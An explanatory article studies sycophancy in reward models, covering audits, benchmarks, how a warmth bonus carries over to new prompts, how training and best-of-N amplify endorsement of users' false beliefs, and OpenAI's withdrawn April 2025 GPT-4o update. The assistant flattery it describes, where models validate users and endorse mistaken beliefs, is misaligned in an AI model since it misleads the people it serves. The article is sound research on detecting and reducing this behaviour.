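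Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs from a collection of human preferences. A language model rewrote the better reply to remove agreement and flattery, and rewrote the worse reply to add them. A stronger language model then judged the new pairs, and the researchers kept the 295 in which it still preferred the reply that people had originally chosen. They report the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (choices that were correct before rewriting and wrong after) / (choices that were correct before rewriting)

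Three of the reward models also appear in Fein and colleagues' study:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user on quiz questions | Picks the worse reply after flattery moves to it |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 13.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 19.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both tests, although the tests use very different replies. The two Skywork models are too close in the last column to tell apart, but the Allen Institute's model is clearly more easily swayed than the Qwen-based one. Across all seven reward models in the benchmark, the rate ranged from 10.5% to 20.5%.

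Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest sycophancy rate of the 18 judges, at 8.1%, although it belonged to the group of evaluators that chose agreeable replies 75–85% of the time in the earlier study. The two findings are compatible because a judge may favour flattery when replies are equally good but still choose the better reply when they differ in quality. In a reward model, a small bonus for flattery can matter even if it rarely overturns a clear difference, because an assistant in training often produces several replies of nearly equal quality.

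These rates could be too low or too high. They may be too low because of the filtering: if the checking model was itself swayed by flattery, it would have rejected some of the pairs in which flattery worked best. They may be too high because some choices change just because the text has changed. For the Llama-based Skywork model, rewriting turned 288 correct choices into wrong ones and 243 wrong choices into correct ones, across all nine kinds of bias tested. The sensitivity rate includes only the 288. Part of the 13.7% may therefore be ordinary instability, though Zhou and colleagues don't give this breakdown for sycophancy alone.

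Liu and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with or deferring to the user instead of responding independently. Their main results on *JudgeBiasBench* combine seven kinds of superficial bias, from length to emotional tone, so a higher score doesn't show that a reward model has become less sycophantic. They measure sycophancy separately, in replies that the reward model helped to select or that came from assistants it helped to train.

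Their method does help diagnose which features a reward model relies on. For each new set of replies, it ranks seven features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much the scores would change if the model relied on them less. For one small Skywork reward model, sycophancy ranked first on a benchmark where the worse replies have the more elaborate style, while length ranked first on a set of real comparisons in which people had rejected the longer reply. The same reward model can therefore depend heavily on sycophancy in one set of replies and much less in another. The ranking is approximate because the internal signals for the seven features had an average correlation of 0.55 with direct measurements of the text.

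### How audits mislead

A reward model could mark down exaggerated flattery and still favour a quieter validating reply, such as one that advises a woman to tell her sister "how much it hurt that you chose to stay away". In a sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise, and the flattering reply praises the "insightful question" and finds it "truly amazing" how well exercise suits good health, although Bharadwaj and colleagues had instructed the rewriter not to go over the top. An auditor can write mild, moderate and strong versions of each reply, because the score may rise with a little validation and fall with a lot.

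Differences in length are harder to avoid, because adding warmth makes a reply longer. The warm correction about the sister has 51 words and the plain one has 31, while the warm endorsing reply has 46 and the plain one has 24. The effect of warmth in the four-reply audit could therefore be partly an effect of length. Length is less likely to explain the effect of endorsement, because the replies compared differ by only five or seven words.

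Longer replies score higher with some reward models and lower with others. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with the same wrong answers. DeBERTa ranked the correct solution above the wrong one 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long. For the Allen Institute's model, the figure fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. If a warm reply is longer than the plain one, the extra length would make DeBERTa's preference for warmth look stronger than it is, and might hide such a preference in the Allen Institute's model. Adding a neutral sentence to the plain reply, such as one about where the railway posts its notices, would bring the lengths closer together without making the reply kinder.

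Even when the replies are well made, a small sample of human choices gives only a rough estimate of how often people prefer the agreeable one. If people choose it in about half of 85 pairs, the true rate could be from about 39% to 61%. An audit needs nearly 400 pairs to reduce the margin of error to five points. Asking more people about each pair makes the majority vote more reliable, but it doesn't make up for having too few prompts.

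Even a large sample of human choices is a poor standard for judging endorsement. In HH-RLHF, people leaned towards replies that agreed inappropriately. A reward model that copied all of their choices would have zero miscalibration but would still reward false agreement. People's choices are a reasonable guide to how warm a reply should be, but whether it should endorse a checkable claim depends on the facts, which the auditor has to establish before scoring anything.

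## Testing the score on prompts unlike the training prompts

An audit covers only the kinds of prompt its designers thought to include, but a reward model will score any prompt and reply. The people whose comparisons trained it may have judged hundreds of replies to people in distress and never read a code review. If the model learned from those comparisons to score warm wording higher, it may also score a friendly code review higher, even if programmers would prefer a blunt one. Whether it does depends on how the model represents warmth.

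### How a bonus reaches a new prompt

The network inside a reward model turns a prompt and a reply into a vector h, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. In the notation that Liu and colleagues use, the score is then

r = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The arithmetic is the same for a strange prompt as for a familiar one, so the score carries no sign that the prompt was unusual.

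For a warm reply and a matched plain reply to prompt x, let Δh(x) be the warm reply's vector minus the plain reply's. The constant cancels, so the warm reply leads by w·Δh(x). If the judge chose the warm reply, one step of training on that comparison changes the weights by

η(1 − σ(Δ)) Δh(x)

where Δ is the warm reply's current lead, 1 − σ(Δ) is the prediction error in the Bradley-Terry loss, and η sets the size of the step. On a different prompt x′, the warm reply's lead then changes by

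η(1 − σ(Δ)) Δh(x)·Δh(x′)

A choice about x therefore affects x′ to the extent that warm wording shifts h in the same direction for both.

Suppose h had only two numbers, and warm wording shifted it by (2, 1) on a distress prompt, (2, 0) on a code review and (−1, 2) on a tax question. If η(1 − σ(Δ)) is 0.1, training on one win for the warm reply to the distress prompt raises that reply's lead by 0.5. It also raises the warm reply's lead on the code review by 0.4, although no judge has seen that prompt, and leaves the lead on the tax question unchanged.

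Training usually changes the rest of the network too, so the formula describes only part of the process. It still suggests the hypothesis that a warmth bonus learned on one kind of prompt will reappear on another if warm wording moves h in much the same direction on both. If the shift depends on context, the bonus need not carry over. To test this, a researcher could write matched replies to many kinds of prompt, average Δh within each kind, and note which averages are closest to the average for distress prompts. Training on distress comparisons alone should then increase the bonus most on those kinds of prompt. If the increases follow an unrelated pattern, the hypothesis is wrong.

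Fein and colleagues ran a similar test for length. They found the average difference in h between long and short correct answers to school maths problems, then removed that direction while scoring replies to the much more varied prompts in RewardBench 2. In DeBERTa, the older model that favours long replies, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so a direction found in maths answers accounted for most of the model's preference for long replies on other subjects. In the Llama-based Skywork model, which gives long maths answers lower scores, removing the direction raised the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.31. Because the choice of source data affected the result, they built a new length direction for a further test on open-ended prompts, using similar prompts.

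Agreement with the user was harder to isolate, since removing one direction removed useful agreement too. Warm wording may behave more like length, because it can be seen in the reply alone, whereas agreement depends on what the user said. But Fein and colleagues didn't look for a warmth direction, so this is a guess.

A feature's direction can also carry over to new prompts while its importance changes, so a feature with little influence on familiar prompts may have a lot on new ones. Liu and colleagues estimated directions for features such as length, confidence and sycophancy from the Skywork comparisons, then used them to correct scores on three other sets. Correcting the feature that had helped most on the Skywork data raised accuracy by 6.6 and 10.1 points on two of the sets but by only 1.0 on the third. Choosing a feature to suit the third set raised accuracy there by 6.0 points.

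### What can be new about a test

A reward model can meet something new in at least four ways, and each needs its own test.

| What is new | Example for a model trained on messages from people in distress | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | Another message about a family quarrel | Comparisons held back from training |
| The topic | A code review or a tax question | Kinds of prompt absent from the comparisons |
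| The style of reply | Advice from a writer or language model that the judges never read | Replies from new sources |
| The assistant's behaviour | Replies from an assistant trained to earn high scores | Replies collected during and after that training |

Developers usually hold back some comparisons and check how often the trained reward model picks the winning reply. These comparisons come from the same collection as the training data, so they share its topics, its judges, and the language models that wrote the replies. If scoring warm replies higher predicts the winners in training, it will also predict the held-back winners. High accuracy on held-back comparisons therefore shows that the model can handle new prompts of a familiar kind, but it is almost no evidence of whether favouring warmth would suit a tax question.

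A reward model can misjudge new replies even on familiar topics, because its scores vary with how closely a reply resembles particular language models' writing. Training an assistant on the score makes such errors more likely, since the assistant may settle on high-scoring phrases that no judge has compared. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the main benchmark correlated with worse results after assistant training.

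### What general benchmarks measure

That benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), checks whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score on chat, reasoning and safety prompts. Malik and colleagues took more care to use new prompts in its successor, RewardBench 2. They drew about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between real users and chatbots, and checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. They call such prompts unseen because no earlier benchmark had used them, but a reward model may still have trained on many prompts of the same kind.

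Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but much of that drop could come from the format. The original compares one good reply with one bad one, while most of RewardBench 2 compares one good reply with three bad ones. A model that scores the good reply higher in 90% of pairs would score it above all three bad replies 73% of the time if its errors were independent (0.9³). The 20-point drop therefore doesn't measure how much worse reward models do on new prompts.

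None of RewardBench 2's six areas tests warmth, but one suggests a useful check. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap among the right ones. In the invented audit of replies to the woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner, the plain and warm corrections are both right answers, and the warm endorsement is a wrong one. The two corrections' scores differ by 0.8, and the plain correction scores 0.2 below the warm endorsement. That model would fail the check because tone affects its score more than truth does.

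*RM-Bench* (2024) tests style more directly. It covers nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the worse reply. Few of its prompts resemble a conversation about someone's life, though. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that only 129 of RM-Bench's 1,327 samples are chat, and the rest concern safety, maths and code.

More recent tests by Liu and colleagues show that the problem has persisted. Their five reward models averaged 52.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench. On a set of real votes in which people chose against the style they usually prefer, the average was 32.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those votes may be careless, so even an excellent model wouldn't score 100%, but random errors would only move the score of a model that ignored style towards 50%, not below it.

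Two of the five models used Yang and colleagues' regularised design from 2024, which had improved accuracy on comparisons from other collections. They scored 48.9% and 50.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, and 36.2% and 34.1% on the votes, where the other three ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%. Better accuracy on other collections evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to a misleading style, and a warmth bonus could also remain after this kind of training.

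### From counselling to everyday prompts

Reward models trained on counselling are more relevant to this question, because their training comparisons favour emotionally supportive replies to one kind of prompt. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help. Twenty language models replied in the role of a psychotherapist, and GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles. The researchers averaged each reply's ratings and built about 36,000 comparisons from pairs whose averages differed by at least one point. Two professional therapists each checked 200 pairs, and one agreed with the labels on 184 and the other on 170.

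The principle of empathy calls for replies that acknowledge the client's feelings as legitimate and understandable. None of the seven principles covers whether the client's beliefs are true. In one test case, a client had feared that people were trying to poison her, although she knew the fear was illogical. The preferred reply acknowledged her distress at length and asked about her other symptoms, without suggesting that anyone had poisoned her. A reward model could learn from such comparisons to favour acknowledgement without learning how to respond to a client who firmly believes something false.

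Zhang and colleagues trained three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 comparisons each. They varied the mix of counselling comparisons and comparisons from HelpSteer2, a general-purpose collection.

| Training comparisons | Accuracy on counselling | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling only | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| Half counselling, half general | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| General only | 85.5% | 88.8% |

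The counselling-only model scored 96.3% on held-back prompts, but this score did not predict that it would get a quarter of the general comparisons wrong. Its confidence was also less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. Its probabilities were off by an average of about 4 percentage points for counselling and 13 for RewardBench.

The counselling test was also easier than it looks. Zhang and colleagues kept only the highest- and lowest-rated replies to each held-back message, and dropped the message if the two ratings differed by less than a point. That removed 967 of the 3,291 messages, presumably including many where it was hard to tell which reply was better. The same twenty language models wrote the replies for training and testing, so a reward model could gain some accuracy just by recognising the writing of language models whose replies usually got higher ratings.

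Mixing the two kinds of data beat general data alone by 0.8 points, although that lead could be chance variation between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues added all the counselling data to HelpSteer2, accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 83.6% to 86.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 86.6% to 87.2% for the larger one.

To explain these gains, they describe two prompts on which the counselling data changed the reward model's choice. The first is a request for instructions on performing an appendectomy on a spouse at home. The original reward model often preferred replies with dangerous advice, while the counselling-trained one preferred an empathetic but firm refusal. The second is a request to expand the sentence "It changed my life." The counselling-trained model favoured sincere and emotional writing over generic text.

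In the first example, the preferred reply was kind but still refused, which suggests that a preference for warmth can carry over without a preference for endorsement. The second suggests that a preference for emotional language carried over from counselling to a writing exercise. But these are two chosen examples, and the replies differed in much more than tone. Zhang and colleagues' results show that counselling data affects scores on other prompts, but they didn't score matched warm and plain replies, so it's unclear how much of the effect is a warmth bonus.

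Transfer in the other direction is uneven. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling that helps people examine their thoughts and habits. They used 118 cases of six sessions each, drawn from real examples, textbooks and simulations. The better reply was the counsellor's original line. Language models wrote the worse replies, each with a subtle fault based on one of 21 bad experiences that therapy clients had reported, such as being judged or not being listened to.

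Malik and colleagues list four of the reward models among the top models for RewardBench 2. The last column shows how often each ranked the counsellor's line above four faulty replies at once.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Counselling, one faulty reply | Counselling, four faulty replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 73.1% | 45.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 83.7% | 60.9% |
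| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 75.5% | 82.5% | 58.9% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 86.5% | 67.0% |

Of the four models, the best on RewardBench 2 is the worst in counselling, and vice versa. The Llama-based Skywork model leads Malik and colleagues' list but came fourteenth of sixteen in counselling. A developer who chose it for its general benchmark scores would have picked one of the weakest judges of therapy replies.

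As with RewardBench 2, scores drop against four faulty replies because the model has to rank the better reply above all four instead of just one. If errors were independent, a model with 86.5% accuracy on pairs would score 56% against four replies, and one with 73.1% would score 29%. Both models did better than that, presumably because their errors cluster on the same difficult prompts. Zhou and colleagues instead take the lower scores as evidence that testing pairs overstates a model's ability.

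A reward model can recognise good therapy without deferring to wrong users. The larger Qwen-based Skywork model came close to the Allen Institute's model in counselling, yet it sided with wrong users least often of the five models tested on the quiz questions described earlier. The Allen Institute's model sided with them in 58.3% of those questions, so a preference for pleasing the client may have helped it in counselling.

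The six models that Zhou and colleagues examined closely also had more trouble with some faults than with others. They picked the counsellor's line in 85.8% of pairs where the fault was misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging or devaluing the client, but in only 79.4% where it was a harmful effect of treatment, such as growing problems or a loss of hope. A preference for warmth could explain this gap, because it would help a model reject a judgemental reply but might not help it reject a comforting one that leaves the client worse off. The benchmark doesn't vary warmth separately, so other explanations are possible. Differences between human and machine writing styles may also have affected the results, because language models wrote all the faulty replies but only some of the good ones.

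Developers of therapy assistants have good reason to give empathy heavy weight. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), 62.7% of 335 patient personas rated empathy as their top priority, but the average importance of all five criteria was similar, ranging from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. A reward model trained on such preferences could learn a large bonus for empathy from prompts where patients welcome it. If the assistant also answers tax questions, its developer needs to know whether the reward model applies the same bonus to those answers.

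### Leaving out one kind of prompt

Published reward models differ in their data, base models and training, so comparing them can't show what caused higher scores for warm replies on new prompts. A developer who has the preference data can run a more controlled test by training a reward model without one kind of prompt and then measuring its preference for warmth on that kind.

The developer first sorts the comparisons by kind of prompt, such as distress, health and tax. The developer also needs to check for prompts that fit more than one kind, because a message from someone in tears over a code review could teach the model about code reviews even after the other code review comparisons have been removed. For each kind, the developer then takes a few hundred new prompts, writes a warm reply and a matching plain reply to each, and asks people to choose between them.

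The reward model trained without one kind of prompt then scores the matched replies to prompts of that kind. The warm replies' average lead in score is the model's *standing preference* for warmth on those prompts, which the developer can compare with people's log-odds of choosing the warm reply. To measure how much of any change comes from having less data, the developer trains a second model after removing the same number of comparisons at random.

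Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons between warm and plain replies, most of them from distress prompts and family quarrels. The reward model is again the simplest possible one: it adds the same bonus to every warm reply. All the figures are invented.

| Kind left out | Comparisons | People choose the warm reply | People's log-odds | Bonus without this kind | Bonus minus people's log-odds |
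|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 3,000 | 75% | +1.10 | +0.70 | −0.40 |
| Family quarrels | 6,000 | 70% | +0.85 | +0.77 | −0.08 |
| Health questions | 400 | 57% | +0.28 | +0.84 | +0.56 |
| Code reviews | 300 | 45% | −0.20 | +0.85 | +1.05 |
| Tax questions | 300 | 40% | −0.41 | +0.86 | +1.27 |

The model's bonus for warmth stays near 0.8 whichever kind of prompt the developer leaves out of training, while people's preference for warmth weakens down the table and then reverses. On tax questions, the model predicts that 70% of people will choose the warm reply, but only 40% do. On distress prompts, the bonus is slightly too small.

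The problem would again barely show in held-out accuracy. Tax questions make up 3% of the collection, so correcting all the model's wrong choices on them would raise overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

A steady bonus shows that the preference carries over, but not whether the model could learn to adapt. To test that, the developer has to add the missing kind of prompt back to the training data. The simplest model still gives every warm reply the same bonus, now 0.82. A more flexible model might move towards −0.41 on tax questions once it has enough examples. If so, collecting more tax comparisons would solve the problem. If the bonus stays high after thousands of them, the model may be representing warmth in much the same way on every kind of prompt. The developer can check this by comparing the shifts in h.

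The bonus might instead follow people's choices even on a kind of prompt that the model never trained on. In that case, the model's representation of warmth would already depend on context, perhaps because of what the base model learned in pretraining. Repeating the test with a different base model would help show whether that was the reason.

Two hundred prompts of each kind, with one person's choice on each, would be enough for most of this table. If 40% of people chose the warm reply, the 95% range for the log-odds of choosing it would be about −0.69 to −0.12, which excludes zero. With only 50 prompts, the range would be −0.97 to +0.16, so the apparent preference for plain replies could be due to chance.

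The model's scores also add uncertainty. If the warm reply's lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, then 200 prompts give its average to within about 0.21, and the difference between the model and people to within about 0.35. That is precise enough to detect the excess of 0.56 on health questions. It is not precise enough to show whether the −0.08 on family quarrels is real, but a difference that small hardly matters. The developer should also repeat each training run a few times, because adding test prompts doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

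When leads vary this much, the average lead doesn't convert directly into a win rate. A constant lead of 0.8 predicts that people will choose the warm reply 69% of the time. Leads that average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5 predict only about 64%, because very large leads can't push a probability above 100%. To compare the leads with how often people actually choose the warm reply, the developer should convert each lead into a probability and then average the probabilities.

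The same test should measure endorsement separately from caring language, because the two do different harm when they carry over to new prompts. Suppose a programmer says that a function works, but its loop skips the last item. The reply "You've clearly put a lot of work into this, but the loop skips the last item" may annoy someone who wanted a shorter review, whereas "Looks right to me" leaves the bug in place.

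Zhang and colleagues sorted their messages into 42 topics, including 2,358 messages on family conflict. Researchers could start with this data, leaving one topic out of training and then testing on it to see how well preferences carry over within counselling. *RM-R1* describes RMB, a benchmark that covers more than 49 real-world scenarios and could supply prompts from outside counselling.

A check that takes less compute can show where retraining would be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues' feature ranking needs no human choices. Their method selected the same features as with the full set in 89% of trials with 100 examples and in 97% with 200. The features don't include warmth, so a developer would need to add it.

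The prompts left out of training can be those in one language. Fang and colleagues trained reward models for role-playing characters in Chinese, then translated the data to train English versions. This avoids relying on a Chinese-trained model to score English, but the English models still learn from choices about Chinese dialogue. For a direct test, a developer could leave one language out of training and ask its native speakers to write warm and plain replies and choose between them. Translated replies would be a poor substitute, because a phrase that sounds kind in one language can sound stiff or overfamiliar in another.

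## What happens when an assistant is trained on the score

A reward model's preference for one kind of reply affects users only when a developer uses the scores. The developer can train an assistant to write replies that score highly, or have an existing assistant write several replies to each message and send the highest-scoring one. Either way, a slightly higher score can make users see that kind of reply much more often.

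### From a lead in score to a share of replies

The usual penalty keeps the assistant close to the *starting assistant*, the version that developers had before this stage of training. Shapira and colleagues study training that maximises

average score − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting assistant's probability for each reply, π is the new assistant's, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. The number β sets how hard the training pushes. A large β makes the penalty small, so the assistant can move a long way in pursuit of a high score. (In the earlier formula for comparing Gemma with Llama, β was the reciprocal of this one.)

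The assistant that does best by this measure has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At β = 1, if one reply scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

The simple reward model fitted earlier to invented comparisons gave every validating reply a bonus of 0.75, even on prompts with a false belief, where raters mostly chose the plain reply. Suppose the starting assistant endorses the belief in 30% of its replies to such prompts, so the odds of endorsement are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e^0.75, or 2.12, which raises them to 0.91, and the assistant then endorses the belief in about 48% of its replies. At β = 2, training multiplies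 the starting odds by 4.48, and the share of endorsing replies rises to 66%.

Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the change in any behaviour under this formula. It equals the covariance between the behaviour and e^(βr), taken over the starting assistant's replies, divided by Z(x). In plain words, a behaviour becomes more common if the replies that show it carry more weight, on average, than the replies that don't. For endorsement, which a reply either contains or doesn't, the change is

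p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

where p is the share of starting replies that endorse the belief, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among endorsing and correcting replies.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the same scores have little effect on an assistant that almost always endorses the belief or almost always corrects it, and a much larger effect on one that does a mix of both. If only 1% of an assistant's replies endorsed the belief, the 0.75 bonus would raise that to about 4% at β = 2, a change of 3 points instead of 36.

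Under light training, where β is small, the change in endorsement is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap between endorsing and correcting replies (Theorem 2). At β = 0.1, the invented example gives 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.75, a rise of about 1.6 points. Over a set of prompts, endorsement therefore rises if the average of p(1 − p) × the gap is positive. If the gaps are equal, a prompt on which the assistant endorses the belief half the time counts about 25 times as much in this average as one on which it does so 1% of the time.

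These two theorems describe an ideal that real training algorithms only approach. They also treat each prompt separately, whereas a real assistant uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on messages from people in distress could therefore change its answers to tax questions, even if the reward model never scored an answer to a tax question. A preference can carry over to new prompts through the assistant as well as through the reward model.

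### A bonus for warmth can raise endorsement

Theorem 1 depends on which qualities occur together in the starting assistant's replies, so training can make endorsement more common even if endorsement itself does not affect the reward model's score.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for warm wording and nothing for endorsing a false belief. Before training, half of the assistant's replies to prompts with a false belief are warm. It endorses the belief in 50% of its warm replies and 10% of its plain ones, or 30% overall. Training at β = 1 raises the share of warm replies to 73% and the endorsement rate to 39%. At β = 2, the endorsement rate reaches 45%. Endorsement rises only because more replies are warm, since the rate within each tone stays the same.

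An audit with matched replies would correctly find that this reward model doesn't favour replies that endorse false beliefs. To predict the result of training, a developer also has to sample the starting assistant's replies and check whether the warm ones endorse false beliefs more often than the others.

Training on a reward model that favours warmth can still reduce endorsement if the model penalises endorsement enough. The reward model in the invented four-reply audit added about 0.9 for warmth and deducted about 0.7 for endorsing the woman's false belief about her sister. With the same starting assistant and β = 1, training on its scores would lower the endorsement rate from 30% to 25%. A developer who had compared only the warm endorsing reply with the plain correcting one would have wrongly predicted a rise, because the endorsing reply scores higher.

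### How a few very high scores can reverse the direction

Theorem 2 uses average scores, but under heavier training the best-scoring replies matter much more than the average ones. At β = 2, a reply that scores 4 gets nearly 3,000 times the weight of a reply that scores 0.

Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.75. Of the endorsing replies, 98% score 0, but 2% contain a phrase that raises their score to 4. Endorsing replies then average 0.08, which is 0.67 below correcting replies, so training seems likely to favour correction. Light training (β = 0.5) does reduce endorsement from 30% to 25%, but stronger training returns it to about 30% at β = 1 and raises it to 85% at β = 2.

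| β | Every endorsing reply gets +0.75 | Every warm reply gets +1, endorsement gets nothing | Correction leads on average, but a few endorsing replies score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 39% | 30% |
| 2 | 66% | 45% | 85% |

Each figure is the share of replies that endorse the false belief.

Shapira and colleagues give an example that reverses the last column. Every endorsing reply scores 1, while most correcting replies score 0 and a few score very high. Light training increases endorsement, but heavy training increases correction. They also plotted real scores for three randomly chosen prompts, and the distributions were skewed to varying degrees, so the average scores of endorsing and correcting replies don't reliably show which kind training will increase.

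An audit can easily miss such replies. They make up 2% of endorsing replies, so a random sample of 64 would contain none of them about 27% of the time. Reading the highest-scoring endorsing replies, as well as comparing averages, helps to catch them. It also helps to repeat both checks during training, because the assistant may start to write such replies more often.

### Sending the best of several replies

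A developer can also use the reward model without training the assistant. In best-of-N, the assistant writes N replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

If every endorsing reply outscores every correcting one, best-of-N shows the user a correction only when all N replies are corrections. With four replies, each with a 30% chance of endorsing, that happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, and the user sees an endorsement the other 76%. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.75.

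In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so endorsement would rise to less than 76%, the most that four replies could produce from a starting point of 30%. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the averages differed by 0.75, best-of-4 would raise endorsement from 30% to only about 41%.

Let U be the share of the starting assistant's replies that score no higher than a given reply. By Theorem 3, best-of-N multiplies that reply's probability by N × U^(N−1), and the change in any behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1). With four replies, the highest-scoring reply becomes nearly four times as likely to reach the user, while a mid-scoring reply becomes half as likely. Unlike the formula for training, this rule is exact, apart from ties.

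Rare high scores can reverse the direction here too. In the example where 2% of endorsing replies score 4, best-of-4 cuts endorsement from 30% to about 3%, because four replies seldom include one of the rare ones. A hundred replies include one often enough that best-of-100 raises endorsement to 45%. A developer who tested the reward model with four replies could therefore miss the increase that occurs with a hundred.

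### Reward gaps on questions of fact

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models give endorsement the higher average score. They used questions from factual and mathematical tests, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

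A language model wrote 128 replies to each prompt. Half followed an instruction to support the user's position, and the other half followed one to put accuracy first and correct the user. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

The reward models gave endorsing replies a higher average score than correcting replies on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and favoured correction on the rest. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. These shares don't show whether training on all the prompts would raise or lower endorsement overall, because that also depends on the size of the score gaps and how often the starting assistant already endorses the user's belief.

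They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a separate assistant. As N grew, the chosen reply endorsed the user's belief more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. The gaps predicted the direction of change even though the researchers had measured them on replies that another model wrote to order, whereas the new assistant wrote its replies without such instructions. A developer could therefore use a test with prepared replies to find the prompts on which choosing by score is likely to make an assistant endorse the user's belief more often.

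To compare this with actual training, Shapira and colleagues tested a public assistant before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version endorsed users' mistaken beliefs more often over the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test, because it compares only one pair of assistants, and the researchers didn't train either of them on the three reward models whose gaps they had measured.

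The 30–40% figure may also partly reflect tone. The instruction to support the user could make replies more encouraging or assertive, and a reward model might score that style highly regardless of what the reply endorses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and didn't control for length or sentiment. In their sample pair about whether muscle turns into fat, the endorsing reply begins "Yes, you're basically right" and the correcting one begins "Actually, the correct answer is No", so a gentler correction might have scored better.

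Some prompts also had no false belief to correct. One asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue, and one template has the user suggest the correct answer. If the count includes such prompts, it could be too high, because endorsing the user's suggestion would do no harm.

The test asks factual questions, none of them from someone who is upset, and the pairs don't separate acknowledgement from endorsement. The results show that a gap in score can push replies towards endorsement, but not how large that gap would be in a personal conversation.

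### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. In the terms used here, the assistant acknowledged and endorsed too much.

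OpenAI trains its assistants on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

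An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal deducts 0.5 for endorsing a false belief, and users' thumbs add 1.0. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs have the rest, endorsement loses 0.2 overall. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, endorsement gains 0.1. For an assistant that starts out endorsing false beliefs 30% of the time, training at β = 2 would lower that rate to 22% with the 80% weight and raise it to 34% with the 60% weight. The primary signal's deduction is the same in both cases, but at 60% weight it is too small to offset what the thumbs add.

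OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or the results of training without the new thumbs signal, so outsiders can't check how much of the change that signal caused. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase.

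Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations of the assistant's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release checks tested for it. The company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

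The trial with users could hardly have corrected the training signal. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between replies and patterns of use. If people press thumbs-up for a reply that wrongly takes their side, they will do so in the trial as well.

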